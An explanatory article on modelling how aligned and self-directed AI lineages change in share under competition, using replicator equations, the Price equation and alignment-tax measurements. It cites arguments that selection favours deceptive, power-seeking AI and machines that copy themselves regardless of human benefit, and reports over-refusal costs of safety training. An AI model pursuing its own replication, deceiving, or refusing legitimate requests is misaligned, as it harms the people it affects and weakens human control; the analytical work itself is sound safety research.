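# Population models of value selection among AI agents: replicator dynamics and the Price equation

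## What a population model of AI values is and what goes into it

A population model describes how the make-up of a group changes when some members leave more successors than others. Biologists developed such models for genes, and economists have since applied them to firms and investors. In the models that concern AI, the members are AI systems, and researchers track the share that are aligned, meaning that their behaviour serves the people they affect. Suppose aligned agents cost a little more to run or earn a little less than their rivals, so developers and customers fund, copy and deploy them less readily. Researchers can use the model to estimate how fast the aligned share would fall and what conditions would prevent the decline.

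Most formal models of this question date from 2026, but the verbal argument is older. Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among companies and militaries would spread whichever AI systems propagate best. He expected the most-copied traits, including deception and power-seeking, to make the AI population dangerous to people.

His argument gives the direction of selection but not its speed. Calculating the speed requires equations, which a few people had begun writing before 2026. The economists Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an economy in which machines build more machines. What follows relies mostly on two models from 2026. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that write their own successors. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution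 and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems and humans as two populations that affect each other's growth.

### Three conditions for selection

Natural selection requires three conditions, which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated without mentioning anything biological: the members of a population vary, successors resemble the members they descend from, and some variants leave more successors than others.

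AI systems vary even when no one intends them to. Developers train models on different data with different methods, and customers adapt them with further training and their own instructions, so two agents in the same job may handle a conflict between profit and a customer's interest quite differently. AI systems also reproduce at unequal rates. Lo and Zhao point to the competition between model families for capital, attention and computing power, and some families end up on far more hardware than others, which can happen without any system wanting copies of itself.

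Inheritance is the condition to watch. Within a single model it is close to perfect, because every copy runs on the same weights, the numerical parameters that hold what the model has learned. Between a model and its successor it depends on what the developer carries across: the architecture, the data, the training recipe, or the older model's outputs, on which developers can train a new model in a process called distillation. Harris expects inheritance to weaken further once AI systems do the designing, since a successor might have little in common with its parent after one generation. If behaviour fails to carry over, unequal reproduction has no lasting effect. A company may run a million copies of a well-behaved model this year, and its next model may owe that one nothing. (An identity called the Price equation keeps the effects of selection and of imperfect copying apart.)

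Meeting the three conditions does not determine which traits spread. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection by people who plan ahead would favour selfish systems at all, since those people may well choose docile ones.

### Choosing the individual, the generation, the offspring and the trait

Someone modelling a population of AI systems has to decide what counts as an individual, which a biologist counting rabbits rarely has to do. The papers decide this differently. Besides the three models above, the table includes a computer simulation from Eicher (2026), *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, in which AI models must pass alignment tests to leave descendants.

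| Model | Individual | Generation | Offspring | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Zhao | A fixed quantum of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model | One cycle of training and deployment, months to a year | Instances that continue into the next cycle | Probability of serving humans at a cost to the instance's own copying |
| Harris | A program | One round of designing successors, with no set calendar length | Successor programs, in proportion to the compute that humans allocate | Any property that a program either has or lacks |
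| Ely and Szentes | A unit of hardware with its software | One round of production, with no set calendar length | Identical machines that the machine builds | How much output the software puts into building machines |
| Eicher | A model that holds a set of beliefs | One round of testing and copying, with no set calendar length | Copies, exact or with some beliefs swapped | The set of beliefs |

Lo and Zhao treat a quantity of compute as the individual and call it an AI instance, so a large deployed model counts as several individuals. Population size therefore measures compute, not the number of models in service. If a developer retires ten small models and uses the same hardware to run one large model, the population size does not change. Instances that share a heritable policy, such as those from one model family or one training recipe, form a lineage.

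The behavior that does best can depend on whether the unit of selection is a single copy of an agent or a whole lineage. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which copies of one agent all face the same choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and the rule in the other 20 percent, and only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce. A single copy does best by always pursuing the task, but a lineage whose copies all do that dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage with the fastest long-run growth divides its copies 80 to 20 between the task and the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

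So the best policy for a copy wipes out its lineage, and a model gives different answers depending on whether it measures success by copy or by lineage. The 80 to 20 split also assumes that copies can act differently from one another. Lo and Zhao work out what happens when every instance in a lineage makes the same choice in any given generation. Mixing then protects nothing, and apart from exact ties selection drives the lineage either to full alignment or to none. They regard independent action as an approximation when several instances belong to one larger deployed model. Copies that share weights and receive similar instructions may well behave more alike than that approximation allows.

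A fitness difference also needs to be reported with the length of the generation it applies to. In Lo and Zhao's model, a cycle lasts between three months and a year, which puts 25 to 120 AI generations inside one human generation. Every handicap in the model applies per cycle. A 5 percent handicap compounds to about 18.5 percent a year if the cycle is a quarter (1 − 0.95⁴), and stays at 5 percent if the cycle is a year.

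The papers make different assumptions about who decides how many copies an AI leaves. Harris defines a program's fitness as the compute that humans choose to allocate to its descendants. Humans cannot dictate which successors a program designs, but they decide which ones to run, based either on results on well-defined jobs or on their own judgement after talking to a program or testing what it produced. Eicher makes this decision mechanical: each model's test score sets its chance of becoming a parent, and one parameter sets how sharply that chance rises with the score. In Ely and Szentes's economy, the machine copies itself. Its software uses output up to a set amount to build identical machines and the rest to make goods for people, while the firm that owns it controls only the electricity. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), a verbal treatment, warns about cases like this. It holds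 that AI agents could evolve values in conflict with human ones if selection came to act on their ability to grow and reproduce independently of their usefulness to people.

The trait in these models is narrower than what most people mean by values. In Lo and Zhao's model it is a single number between 0 and 1, the probability that an instance takes the aligned action, which gives up a fraction c of the instance's resources to provide a service to humans. An instance that takes the other action, called self-directed, puts all its resources into its own replication. Their definition explicitly concerns behaviour and its consequences for reproduction, and leaves internal objectives aside. Eicher comes a little closer to the everyday notion by giving each belief two numbers, one for how well it scores on a test and one for its effect on the world.

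### The replicator equation

With these choices made, the arithmetic of selection is short. Let $x_i$ be the share of type $i$ in the population, and let $w_i$ be its fitness, meaning the number of copies, or the compute, that each member passes on to the next generation. The average fitness of the population is $\bar w = \sum_j x_j w_j$. Then

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t)\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w(t)}$$

This is the replicator equation in discrete form. A type with above-average fitness gains share in proportion to its advantage, and a type with below-average fitness shrinks. Harris's model contains this step, after which he lets the successors differ from their parents. When generations overlap and growth runs continuously, each type has a growth rate $r_i$ per unit of time and the rule becomes

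$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average growth rate.

Now take only two types, aligned (A) and self-directed (S). The selection coefficient $s$ is the proportional difference in their fitness per generation, so that $w_A = (1-s)\,w_S$. (Measured against the weaker type, a 5 percent gap comes to 5.3 percent, so it pays to check which base an author uses.) Write the discrete equation once for each type and divide one by the other. The average fitness cancels, which leaves

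$$\frac{x_A(t+1)}{x_S(t+1)} = (1-s)\,\frac{x_A(t)}{x_S(t)}$$

The ratio on each side is the odds of the aligned type. Every generation multiplies these odds by the same factor, $1-s$, whatever the current shares, so the log-odds fall by $-\ln(1-s)$ per generation. Plotted against generations, the log-odds form a straight line with a slope of approximately $-s$ when $s$ is small.

Suppose aligned agents start at 90 percent of the population and have 5 percent lower fitness than the other agents. The ratio of aligned agents to others starts at 9 to 1 and falls by 5 percent each generation.

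| Generation | Aligned share | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.00 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 76% | 3.23 | 1.17 |
| 43 | 50% | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 60 | 29% | 0.41 | −0.88 |
| 86 | 10% | 0.11 | −2.21 |

The share falls from 90 to 50 percent in $\ln 9 / 0.0513 \approx 43$ generations and from 50 to 10 percent in another 43, because both falls cover the same distance in log-odds. With the range of cycle lengths in Lo and Zhao, 43 generations take between 11 and 43 years. The fall to 50 percent would take about 219 generations with a 1 percent fitness disadvantage and about 10 with a 20 percent disadvantage.

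The aligned share falls unevenly even though the fitness gap stays constant. It drops by half a percentage point in the first generation and by 1.3 points per generation at around 50 percent. A population that is 99 percent aligned would take about 47 generations to fall to 90 percent. Someone tracking only the percentage could think for a long time that little was happening, whereas the log-odds would show the full slope from the start, if anyone could measure the rare type accurately enough.

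Lo and Zhao give the same calculation in another form. They assume that humans reward aligned and self-directed instances alike, that alignment reduces fitness by 5 percent, and that disasters striking every AI system at once are rare. Over 50 AI generations, which equal one human generation in their example, the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 0.077 of its starting value. If the ratio started at 9 to 1, aligned instances would end up as roughly 41 percent of the population.

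A perfectly straight line requires a constant fitness gap, which is not generally assumed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes two lineages in a changing environment, where the gap can vary. Lineage 1 makes up a share $q$ of the $N$ individuals. A fraction $f_1$ of its members take action a, and the rest take action b. In lineage 2, the fraction taking action a is $f_2$. In a generation that rewards action a, only those who took it reproduce, and each leaves $m$ offspring. Lineage 1 then contributes $m f_1 q N$ of the $m \bar f N$ offspring, where $\bar f$ is the population average of $f$, so its new share is $q f_1/\bar f$. This is the replicator equation again, with fitness that depends on the environment.

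With $f_1 = 0.8$ and $f_2 = 0.5$, the odds of lineage 1 are multiplied by 1.6 in a generation when action a is rewarded and by 0.4 when action b is rewarded. The natural log of the odds therefore rises by about 0.47 or falls by about 0.92. Over many generations, the average change determines which lineage comes to dominate. If action a is rewarded in 80 percent of generations, the average is about 0.19 per generation, which favors lineage 1.

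Lo and Zhao prove the general version for AI lineages. The logarithm of one type's size relative to another's, divided by the number of generations, converges to the difference between their average logarithmic growth rates. Chance deviations in the logarithm itself grow only with the square root of the number of generations, so it still follows a straight-line trend with noise around it. The trend itself bends if the fitness gap depends on the state of the population, for instance when a growing number of AI instances has to share a limited supply of human help.

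### Shares and numbers

Average fitness cancels out of the odds, so the shares do not change if every type's fitness is multiplied by the same number, for example because chips become cheaper or investors more generous. Harris therefore uses an abundance vector to record how much of each program exists and a separate frequency vector to record the proportions. Outside constraints on resources may raise or lower the total without affecting the proportions.

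Aligned agents can grow in number while their share of the population shrinks. In a population that starts with 900 aligned and 100 self-directed instances, let the number of self-directed ones grow by 10 percent per generation. If the aligned ones have 5 percent lower fitness, their number grows by 4.5 percent (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). After 43 generations there are about 5,970 aligned instances, more than six times the starting number, but about 6,020 self-directed ones. A developer who looked only at sales of aligned systems would see steady growth and miss the decline in their share.

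For the fate of the people involved, shares are not enough, and numbers have to come back in. Lo and Zhao write human population growth per human generation as

$$\gamma_H + \Lambda(\nu)\,\big[f_A\,\beta_+ - (1-f_A)\,\beta_-\big]$$

Here $\gamma_H$ is the growth rate without AI, $f_A$ is the aligned share, and $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are the benefit of aligned activity and the harm of self-directed activity. The weight $\Lambda$, which multiplies the bracket, rises with $\nu$, the number of AI instances per human. If $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are equal, the bracket in the example above starts at $0.8\beta_+$, reaches zero at about generation 43 and then turns negative. $\Lambda$ keeps rising as long as AI instances multiply faster than people do.

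## Separating selection from copying change with the Price equation

The replicator equation tracks how shares move between types and holds each type's behaviour fixed. But a developer replaces its AI model every few months, and the new model may mislead customers more or less often than the old one, so the population's average behaviour can shift even if no customer switches supplier. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits the total change in that average into a part due to shifting shares and a part due to successors that differ from their predecessors.

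### The derivation

Harris derives the equation for discrete generations. The shares $x_i$, the fitnesses $w_i$ and the average fitness $\bar w$ have the same meaning as in the replicator equation. Let $z_i$ be any number that describes lineage $i$, such as the fraction of cases in which its agents act in the interest of the people they affect. The population average is $\bar z = \sum_i x_i z_i$.

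If only selection acts, the new shares are $x_i^{\text{sel}} = x_i\,w_i/\bar w$. Next, let each lineage's successors differ from their parents by $\Delta z_i$ on average. The new population average is then $\sum_i x_i^{\text{sel}}(z_i + \Delta z_i)$, and subtracting the old one leaves

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i \left(x_i^{\text{sel}} - x_i\right) z_i + \sum_i x_i^{\text{sel}}\,\Delta z_i$$

In the first sum, $x_i^{\text{sel}} - x_i$ equals $x_i\,(w_i/\bar w - 1)$. Because $w_i/\bar w$ averages to 1 across the population, that sum is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait:

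$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, z\right) + \sum_i x_i^{\text{sel}}\,\Delta z_i$$

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when lineages with a high $z$ tend to have above-average fitness, negative when they tend to have below-average fitness, and zero when $z$ and fitness are uncorrelated. For AI agents, it represents compute, users or money moving from one lineage to another. If customers drift from a cautious model family to a less scrupulous one, the average $z$ changes even though neither family has.

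The second sum, the transmission term, averages the differences between successors and the systems they replace, giving more weight to lineages that selection has enlarged. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, describes it as everything that does not come from a change in frequencies. For AI, this includes the effects of a new training run, revised instructions, or an update that makes a model more eager to please.

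### Three lineages, one generation

Take three lineages that differ in how often their agents behave in an aligned way.

| Lineage | Share | Aligned rate | Fitness | Share after selection | Successors' aligned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.446 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.297 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.257 | 0.20 |
| Population | 1.00 | 0.670 | 1.01 | 1.000 | 0.602 |

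The average aligned rate starts at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.670. Average fitness is 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.26 = 1.01. Each lineage's share after selection is its starting share times its fitness, divided by 1.01. Lineage 1's share falls by about five percentage points and lineage 3's rises by nearly six.

With the new shares and the old behaviour, the average would be 0.446 × 0.9 + 0.297 × 0.6 + 0.257 × 0.2 = 0.631, so the selection term is 0.631 − 0.670 = −0.039. During copying, the behaviour value falls by 0.05 in lineage 1 and by 0.02 in lineage 2, and stays the same in lineage 3, so the transmission term is 0.446 × (−0.05) + 0.297 × (−0.02) = −0.028. Before rounding, the terms are −0.0393 and −0.0282, which add up to −0.0675 and lower the average to just under 0.6025, shown as 0.602 in the table. Selection accounts for 58 percent of the fall.

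Someone who saw only the fall from 0.670 to 0.602 could not tell selection from copying change, and the two respond to different measures. Shrinking the selection term requires narrowing the fitness gap, for instance through purchasing rules, subsidies or liability that make the less scrupulous lineage costlier to run. Lo and Zhao find that alignment can survive selection if human rewards go specifically to aligned instances; rewards that go to every instance alike leave the aligned ones at a disadvantage. Buyers, investors and governments control most of these measures. Whoever trains the successor controls the transmission term, and can test whether the successor still behaves as its predecessor did and hold it back if it does not.

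The average would still fall under either measure alone, to 0.639 if all three lineages had equal fitness and to 0.631 if every successor copied its parent perfectly. Equalising fitness also makes the transmission loss slightly larger, 0.031 instead of 0.028, because lineage 1, whose successors lose the most in copying, then keeps its half of the population.

The selection term falls to zero once one lineage has taken over, because it depends on differences between lineages. In the example, selection could not push the average below 0.2, the rate of the least aligned lineage. The transmission term doesn't depend on these differences, so average alignment can keep falling even in a population of identical agents, as long as successors are less aligned than their predecessors.

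Over many generations, copying change can also alter the strength of selection. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao add learning to the two-lineage model described earlier, in which the trait is how often agents take a given action. After the environment changes, only one lineage already behaves in the best way for the new conditions. If the other learns and passes on what it learned, closing a fraction $\lambda$ of its remaining gap each generation, the two lineages become more alike and selection between them weakens. In the long run, $\lambda$ alone sets the speed at which the population's average approaches the best behaviour.

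With the numbers used earlier for that model (the new conditions favour an 80 percent rate and the old lineage has a 50 percent rate), selection alone eventually closes about 17.5 percent of the gap per generation. Learning that closes 30 percent per generation is faster, but learning that closes 10 percent is slower than selection alone, because it removes the fitness difference before the better lineage can take over. So a researcher who adds up the two terms for one generation cannot assume that removing one would leave the other unchanged.

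### Fisher's theorem

The trait $z$ can be anything, including fitness. Put $z_i = w_i$ and assume perfect copying, so that $\Delta z_i = 0$. The transmission term vanishes and the covariance of fitness with itself is a variance:

$$\Delta \bar w = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(w)}{\bar w} \ge 0$$

This is a discrete-time version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which R. A. Fisher published in 1930. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls, and it rises whenever the lineages differ in fitness.

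In the three-lineage example, the variance of fitness is 0.0229, and average fitness rises from 1.010 to 1.033. In the same generation, the average aligned rate falls to 0.631, even with perfect copying. Fitness measures copies or compute passed on, so average fitness can rise steadily while the population becomes worse for the people it affects.

The theorem fails when successors differ from their parents, because the transmission term returns to the equation and can be negative. In the example, a loss of a little over 2 percent in the fitness of the average successor would cancel the whole gain. In biology, most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, but mutations are rare and small enough that the theorem can hold approximately. Harris expects AI systems that design their own successors to be very far from that regime. In his extreme case, each program designs exactly one successor,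 so only one program exists at any time, the variance in fitness is zero, and selection has no effect. Average fitness then depends only on the designs and can fall to zero.

Besides perfect copying, the derivation assumes that a lineage's fitness stays fixed. But an unchanged model can lose fitness because a rival cut its prices or customers' tastes changed, and that loss also enters the transmission term.

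### Between developers and within them

AI lineages sit inside companies, and companies compete as well. Price himself produced a version of the equation for such nested populations, as Lehtonen (2020), in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, notes. Let $W_g$ be the average fitness of developer $g$'s models and $Z_g$ their average trait. Multiplying through by $\bar w$, the change becomes

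$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}_g(W_g, Z_g) + \operatorname{E}_g\!\left[\operatorname{Cov}_i(w_{ig}, z_{ig})\right] + \operatorname{E}\!\left[w_{ig}\,\Delta z_{ig}\right]$$

where $i$ runs over the models of one developer and each average weights developers and models by their share. The first term is selection between developers. The second is selection among each developer's own models, averaged over developers, and the third is transmission, as before. The total is the same as in the simple version, since the first two terms only cut one covariance into two pieces.

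Selection between developers and selection within them can have opposite signs. Suppose two developers have equal shares of the agent population and copying is perfect. Developer A's agents are 80 percent aligned and developer B's are 20 percent aligned. Within each developer, aligned agents have 5 percent lower fitness than the others. Customers trust A more, so fitness is 1.14 for A's aligned agents and 1.20 for its other agents, compared with 0.855 and 0.90 at B. After one generation, the aligned share falls from 80 to 79.2 percent at A and from 20 to 19.2 percent at B, but the share in the whole population rises from 50 to 53 percent because A has grown relative to B. Selection between developers contributes +0.038 to this change, and selection within them contributes −0.008.

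If nothing else changes, the aligned share peaks at about 66 percent in generation 10 and falls back to 50 percent by generation 27. By then A has nearly the whole market and little left to gain from other developers, while the handicap inside A keeps lowering the aligned share. In this model, competition between companies protects aligned behaviour only while companies differ in how aligned their agents are.

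Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the multilevel Price equation to firms that employ both people and AI agents. His trait is performance, meaning how well a unit does its work, and he leaves out the transmission term. He splits selection within a firm into one covariance for people and one for AI agents. For people, fitness could be promotions or budget authority. For AI agents, he suggests using how often the firm uses a system, how much computing power it allocates to it, and how often it updates it. The covariance for AI agents need not be positive, since a firm may limit a very capable system over worries about control.

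Harré also adds two cross terms. One pairs the fitness of people with the performance of the AI they work with, and the other pairs the AI's fitness with the people's performance. These terms are harder to justify. A Price equation multiplies each unit's fitness by that unit's own trait, so the cross terms follow if a person and an AI system form a single unit whose fitness and performance are the sums over its two members. They do not follow for a firm where staff and software come and go separately. Harré lists measuring these terms with real company data as an open question.

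His more useful contribution may be his treatment of remedies. He treats a firm's rules as devices that change the covariances, using the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. The rule adds a penalty that grows with each player's record of past defections. Payoffs in his version are years in jail, and a player no longer gains by defecting once the penalty exceeds one year. Firms with different rules then compete, and rule sets spread according to a replicator equation that subtracts the cost of monitoring and enforcement from their benefits, so a rule that prevents defection can still die out if it is too expensive to run.

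### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation is an identity. It holds for any two populations whose members can be matched as parents and offspring, regardless of how AI systems or markets work, so no data could contradict it. For the same reason, it gives no forecast by itself. Suppose the three lineages go through a second generation. If their fitness stays at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, the selection term is −0.041, close to the first generation's. If regulators restrict lineage 3 and its fitness drops to 0.8, the term is +0.011. The equation holds in both cases, so a forecaster needs a theory of what determines fitness to choose between them.

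The covariance also includes growth due to chance, as when a lineage grows because a celebrity happened to mention it. The workshop report *Natural Selection beyond Life* makes the same point about biological traits. Gardner defines fitness as an expected value over the possible outcomes, which removes luck from the definition, but a researcher who observes only one history still has to estimate that expectation.

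Matching parents to offspring can also be ambiguous. Gardner's derivation assigns each offspring to exactly one parent, but a new AI model may have learned from the outputs of several older ones. Suppose a model with an aligned rate of 0.5 learned from both lineage 1 (0.9) and lineage 3 (0.2). If the researcher assigns it to lineage 1, that lineage looks fitter and its copying looks worse. If the researcher assigns it to lineage 3, that less aligned lineage looks fitter and its copying looks better. The total change is the same, but the split between selection and transmission is different.

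Biologists have argued for years about whether an identity like the Price equation explains anything. Matthijs van Veelen, the most persistent critic, and his co-authors compared it to a footballer who, when asked how his team will win, answers that it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that answer. He argues that the equation gives a general definition of selection, which no particular model could do, and that people who want predictions should build a model with specific assumptions. Luque and Baravalle (2021), in *The mirror of physics*, go further and propose the equation as the core of a general theory that would unify evolutionary biology.

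Van Veelen's objection goes deeper than the joke. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020) he argues that its generality comes at a price, because the terms lose their meaning unless the data fit a suitable model. The dispute turns on a second way to write the selection term:

$$\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, z\right) = \beta\,\operatorname{Var}(z)$$

Here $\beta$ is the slope of the straight line that best fits relative fitness against the trait. Gardner stresses that the product is exact however badly the line fits. Van Veelen objects to the slope taken alone. Statisticians estimate a slope for a model they have reason to believe, and the estimate is meaningless if the model is misspecified. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* argues that users of the Price equation force non-linear relations into linear ones.

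For the three lineages, the variance of the aligned rate is 0.0721, so $\beta$ is −0.039/0.0721, or about −0.55. Fitness falls steeply between lineages 3 and 2 and much more gently between 2 and 1, and the slope combines these differences in a way that depends on the size of each lineage. It therefore can't be read as a fixed effect of alignment, with ten more points of aligned behaviour reducing fitness by 5.5 percent. If lineage 3 left the market, the slope would be −0.36, although nothing about the remaining lineages had changed. Gardner is right that the accounting for the current generation is correct, but van Veelen's problem arises when the slope is used to forecast.

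According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price wrote to the biologist W. D. Hamilton in August 1973 that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population. He had been trying to test whether variation in human enzymes was neutral, and the equation was of little help.

Van Veelen has since proposed an alternative in *The Generalized Price Equation*, a family of such identities with one for each model that might have produced the data. Researchers choose among them using the ordinary statistical criteria for choosing a model. Every identity is true of any data, but each has a meaningful interpretation only if its own model is right. The slope form of the original equation belongs to the simplest linear model. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, he applies the idea to the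 condition under which selection favours altruism toward relatives. The sympathetic commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* acknowledges that his method, like the linear one, does not predict the outcome of selection. The advantage of his method is that its parameters describe the interaction under study. For AI agents, this means choosing a model of how alignment affects fitness before interpreting any slope.

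## Expressing the cost of alignment as a fitness difference

Any population model of value selection must include a number for how much an agent loses by behaving in an aligned way. AI researchers call this loss the alignment tax. They have measured it many times, but mostly as points lost on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), whereas the replicator equation requires it as copies, compute or users lost in the next generation.

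### What the term covers

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, in *aligning adds time*, that a careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner. He had no data on AI and argued from other engineering, such as NASA projects that paid 100 times as much per line for nearly bug-free code. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the term more broadly as the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned alternative, including developer time, compute and lost performance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished between finding the will to pay the tax and reducing it.

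In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separated lost performance (including refusals of legitimate requests), development expense and delay before release. The cost in Lo and Zhao's model differs from all three. It is the resources that an aligned instance uses to provide a service to people.

The selection coefficient, $s = 1 - w_A/w_S$, expresses these costs on a common scale. If the two types differ only in alignment, $s$ equals the cost of alignment, $c$.

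| Cost | Selection coefficient | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction $T$ more compute per job | $T/(1+T)$ | The developer has a fixed amount of compute |
| Release $d$ months later than rivals | $1-e^{-gd}$, with growth rate $g$ per month | The lineage does not grow while it waits |
| Refusals that lose a fraction $\rho$ of revenue | $\rho$ | Next generation's compute is proportional to revenue |
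| Fraction $c$ of resources spent serving people | $c$ | All other resources go into copies |

Leike suggested measuring lost performance as extra compute too, by asking how much more a developer must spend running the aligned model to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to produce two answers for each job and use the better one, the tax is 100 percent, and a fixed stock of chips serves half as many jobs. For four answers on a tenth of all jobs, Leike gives 40 percent, but the extra compute is 30 percent because those jobs needed one answer anyway. Slower responses reduce fitness only if customers leave or the agent ties up hardware for longer.

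Suppose a lineage's compute doubles every year while its newest model is on sale. A three-month delay in each generation then gives $s$ = 16 percent, and a nine-month delay gives 41 percent. Leike reports that alignment work took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and about three once it could reuse code and data. Rivals also need some of that time, so $s$ depends only on the difference in delay.

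Refusing 2 percent of requests may cost less than 2 percent of revenue if those requests bring in less than the average request. It may cost 10 percent if a tenth of the customers run into refusals and take all their work elsewhere. The last row of the table is exact in Lo and Zhao's model, where in a normal cycle a self-directed instance leaves $m$ offspring and an aligned one leaves $m(1-c)$. If a company pays for the service out of money its shareholders would have received, it loses no copies.

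The table omits development expense because a developer may pay it only once. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3, and that most of this expense did not depend on the size of the model. A one-off fitness loss of 20 percent multiplies the odds of the aligned type by 0.8. A loss of 2 percent in every generation has a larger cumulative effect from the twelfth generation on.

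### Measured costs

The alignment tax was small in early measurements. InstructGPT's performance dropped in question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the later training. Leike adds that alignment training sometimes raised benchmark scores, making the tax negative in those cases.

Losses were much larger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that answered most harmful questions. They trained copies of it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two sets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning. They then tested the models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and 1,000 harmful questions.

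| s1.1-32B | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safest version scored below the 40.8 percent that the underlying model reached before any reasoning training. The drop in score varied between models. A DeepSeek model of the same size lost one point on the science questions with SafeChain, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

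Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because SafeChain's examples came from a closely related model. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a smaller model, s1.1-7B, in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 57.8 percent to 18.5, 40.7 or 21.1 percent, depending on the safety data. When the model first rewrote the same examples in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7, 44.1 and 42.3 percent, and average safety scores stayed above 96 percent. In two of the three cases, most of the loss came from the wording of the examples, but a loss of 9 to 16 points remained across all three.

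Other results cast more doubt on whether the tax is unavoidable. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, restricted safety training to a small low-rank change in the model's weights. Across several model sizes and four reasoning benchmarks, the resulting models were as safe as those given full training and reasoned nearly as well as the originals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic alignment data during pretraining had a marginal effect on capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such work, concludes that the studies measure different aspects of the trade-off and do not justify assuming a loss.

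The definition of the tax can also hide its sign. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after safety training from the score before it, so an improvement counts as a negative tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) records a tax of zero whenever reasoning does not get worse. A population model needs the first definition, because a negative cost makes the aligned share grow.

None of these figures is a selection coefficient for a commercial system. In the experiments of Huang and of Xie, the models were small and open, and safety training was a short stage at the end, which took Huang and colleagues 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors. Customer choices also played no part in the results.

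### From a benchmark loss to a selection coefficient

Suppose safety training lowers a model's accuracy from 60 to 57 percent, a proportional loss of 5 percent. We can convert this loss into a fitness difference by making four assumptions.

1. A fraction $q$ of customers' jobs resembles the benchmark, and the other jobs are unaffected.
2. Customers notice wrong answers and run the job again, so an affected job costs 60/57 times as much, or 5.3 percent more.
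3. The developer passes the average extra cost on in its price, and users in the next generation fall in proportion to the price ratio raised to the power $-\eta$. For small gaps, a price 1 percent above the rival's loses about $\eta$ percent of users per generation.
4. Each lineage's next generation of compute is proportional to its users, and its users in that generation start from this new base.

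Together they give

$$s = 1 - (1 + 0.053\,q)^{-\eta}$$

| Jobs affected | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 5 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% |

The same benchmark loss can produce a fitness loss anywhere from half a percent to 40 percent, depending on $\eta$. Customers tied to a supplier by long contracts would have a low $\eta$. Leike thought API customers could switch so easily that a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive. The value of $\eta$ has to come from market data, because benchmarks don't measure it.

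The decline depends on the fourth assumption. If buyers instead compare prices every year without regard to what they used before, a constant price gap shifts the shares once, after which they stay constant and $s$ is zero. The selection coefficient stays nonzero only if the advantage compounds, for instance because this year's revenue pays for next year's training run.

### Whether the cost is negative

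People often prefer aligned systems. Human evaluators on average preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. If buyers behave like those evaluators, alignment raises fitness and $s$ is negative.

However, the evaluators judged how well the model served its user, whereas the aligned agents in a population model serve everyone they affect, including non-customers. A debt-collection agency may well pay more for an agent that follows instructions and less for one that refuses to mislead debtors. Leike also notes that the InstructGPT comparison leaves out the cost of content restrictions.

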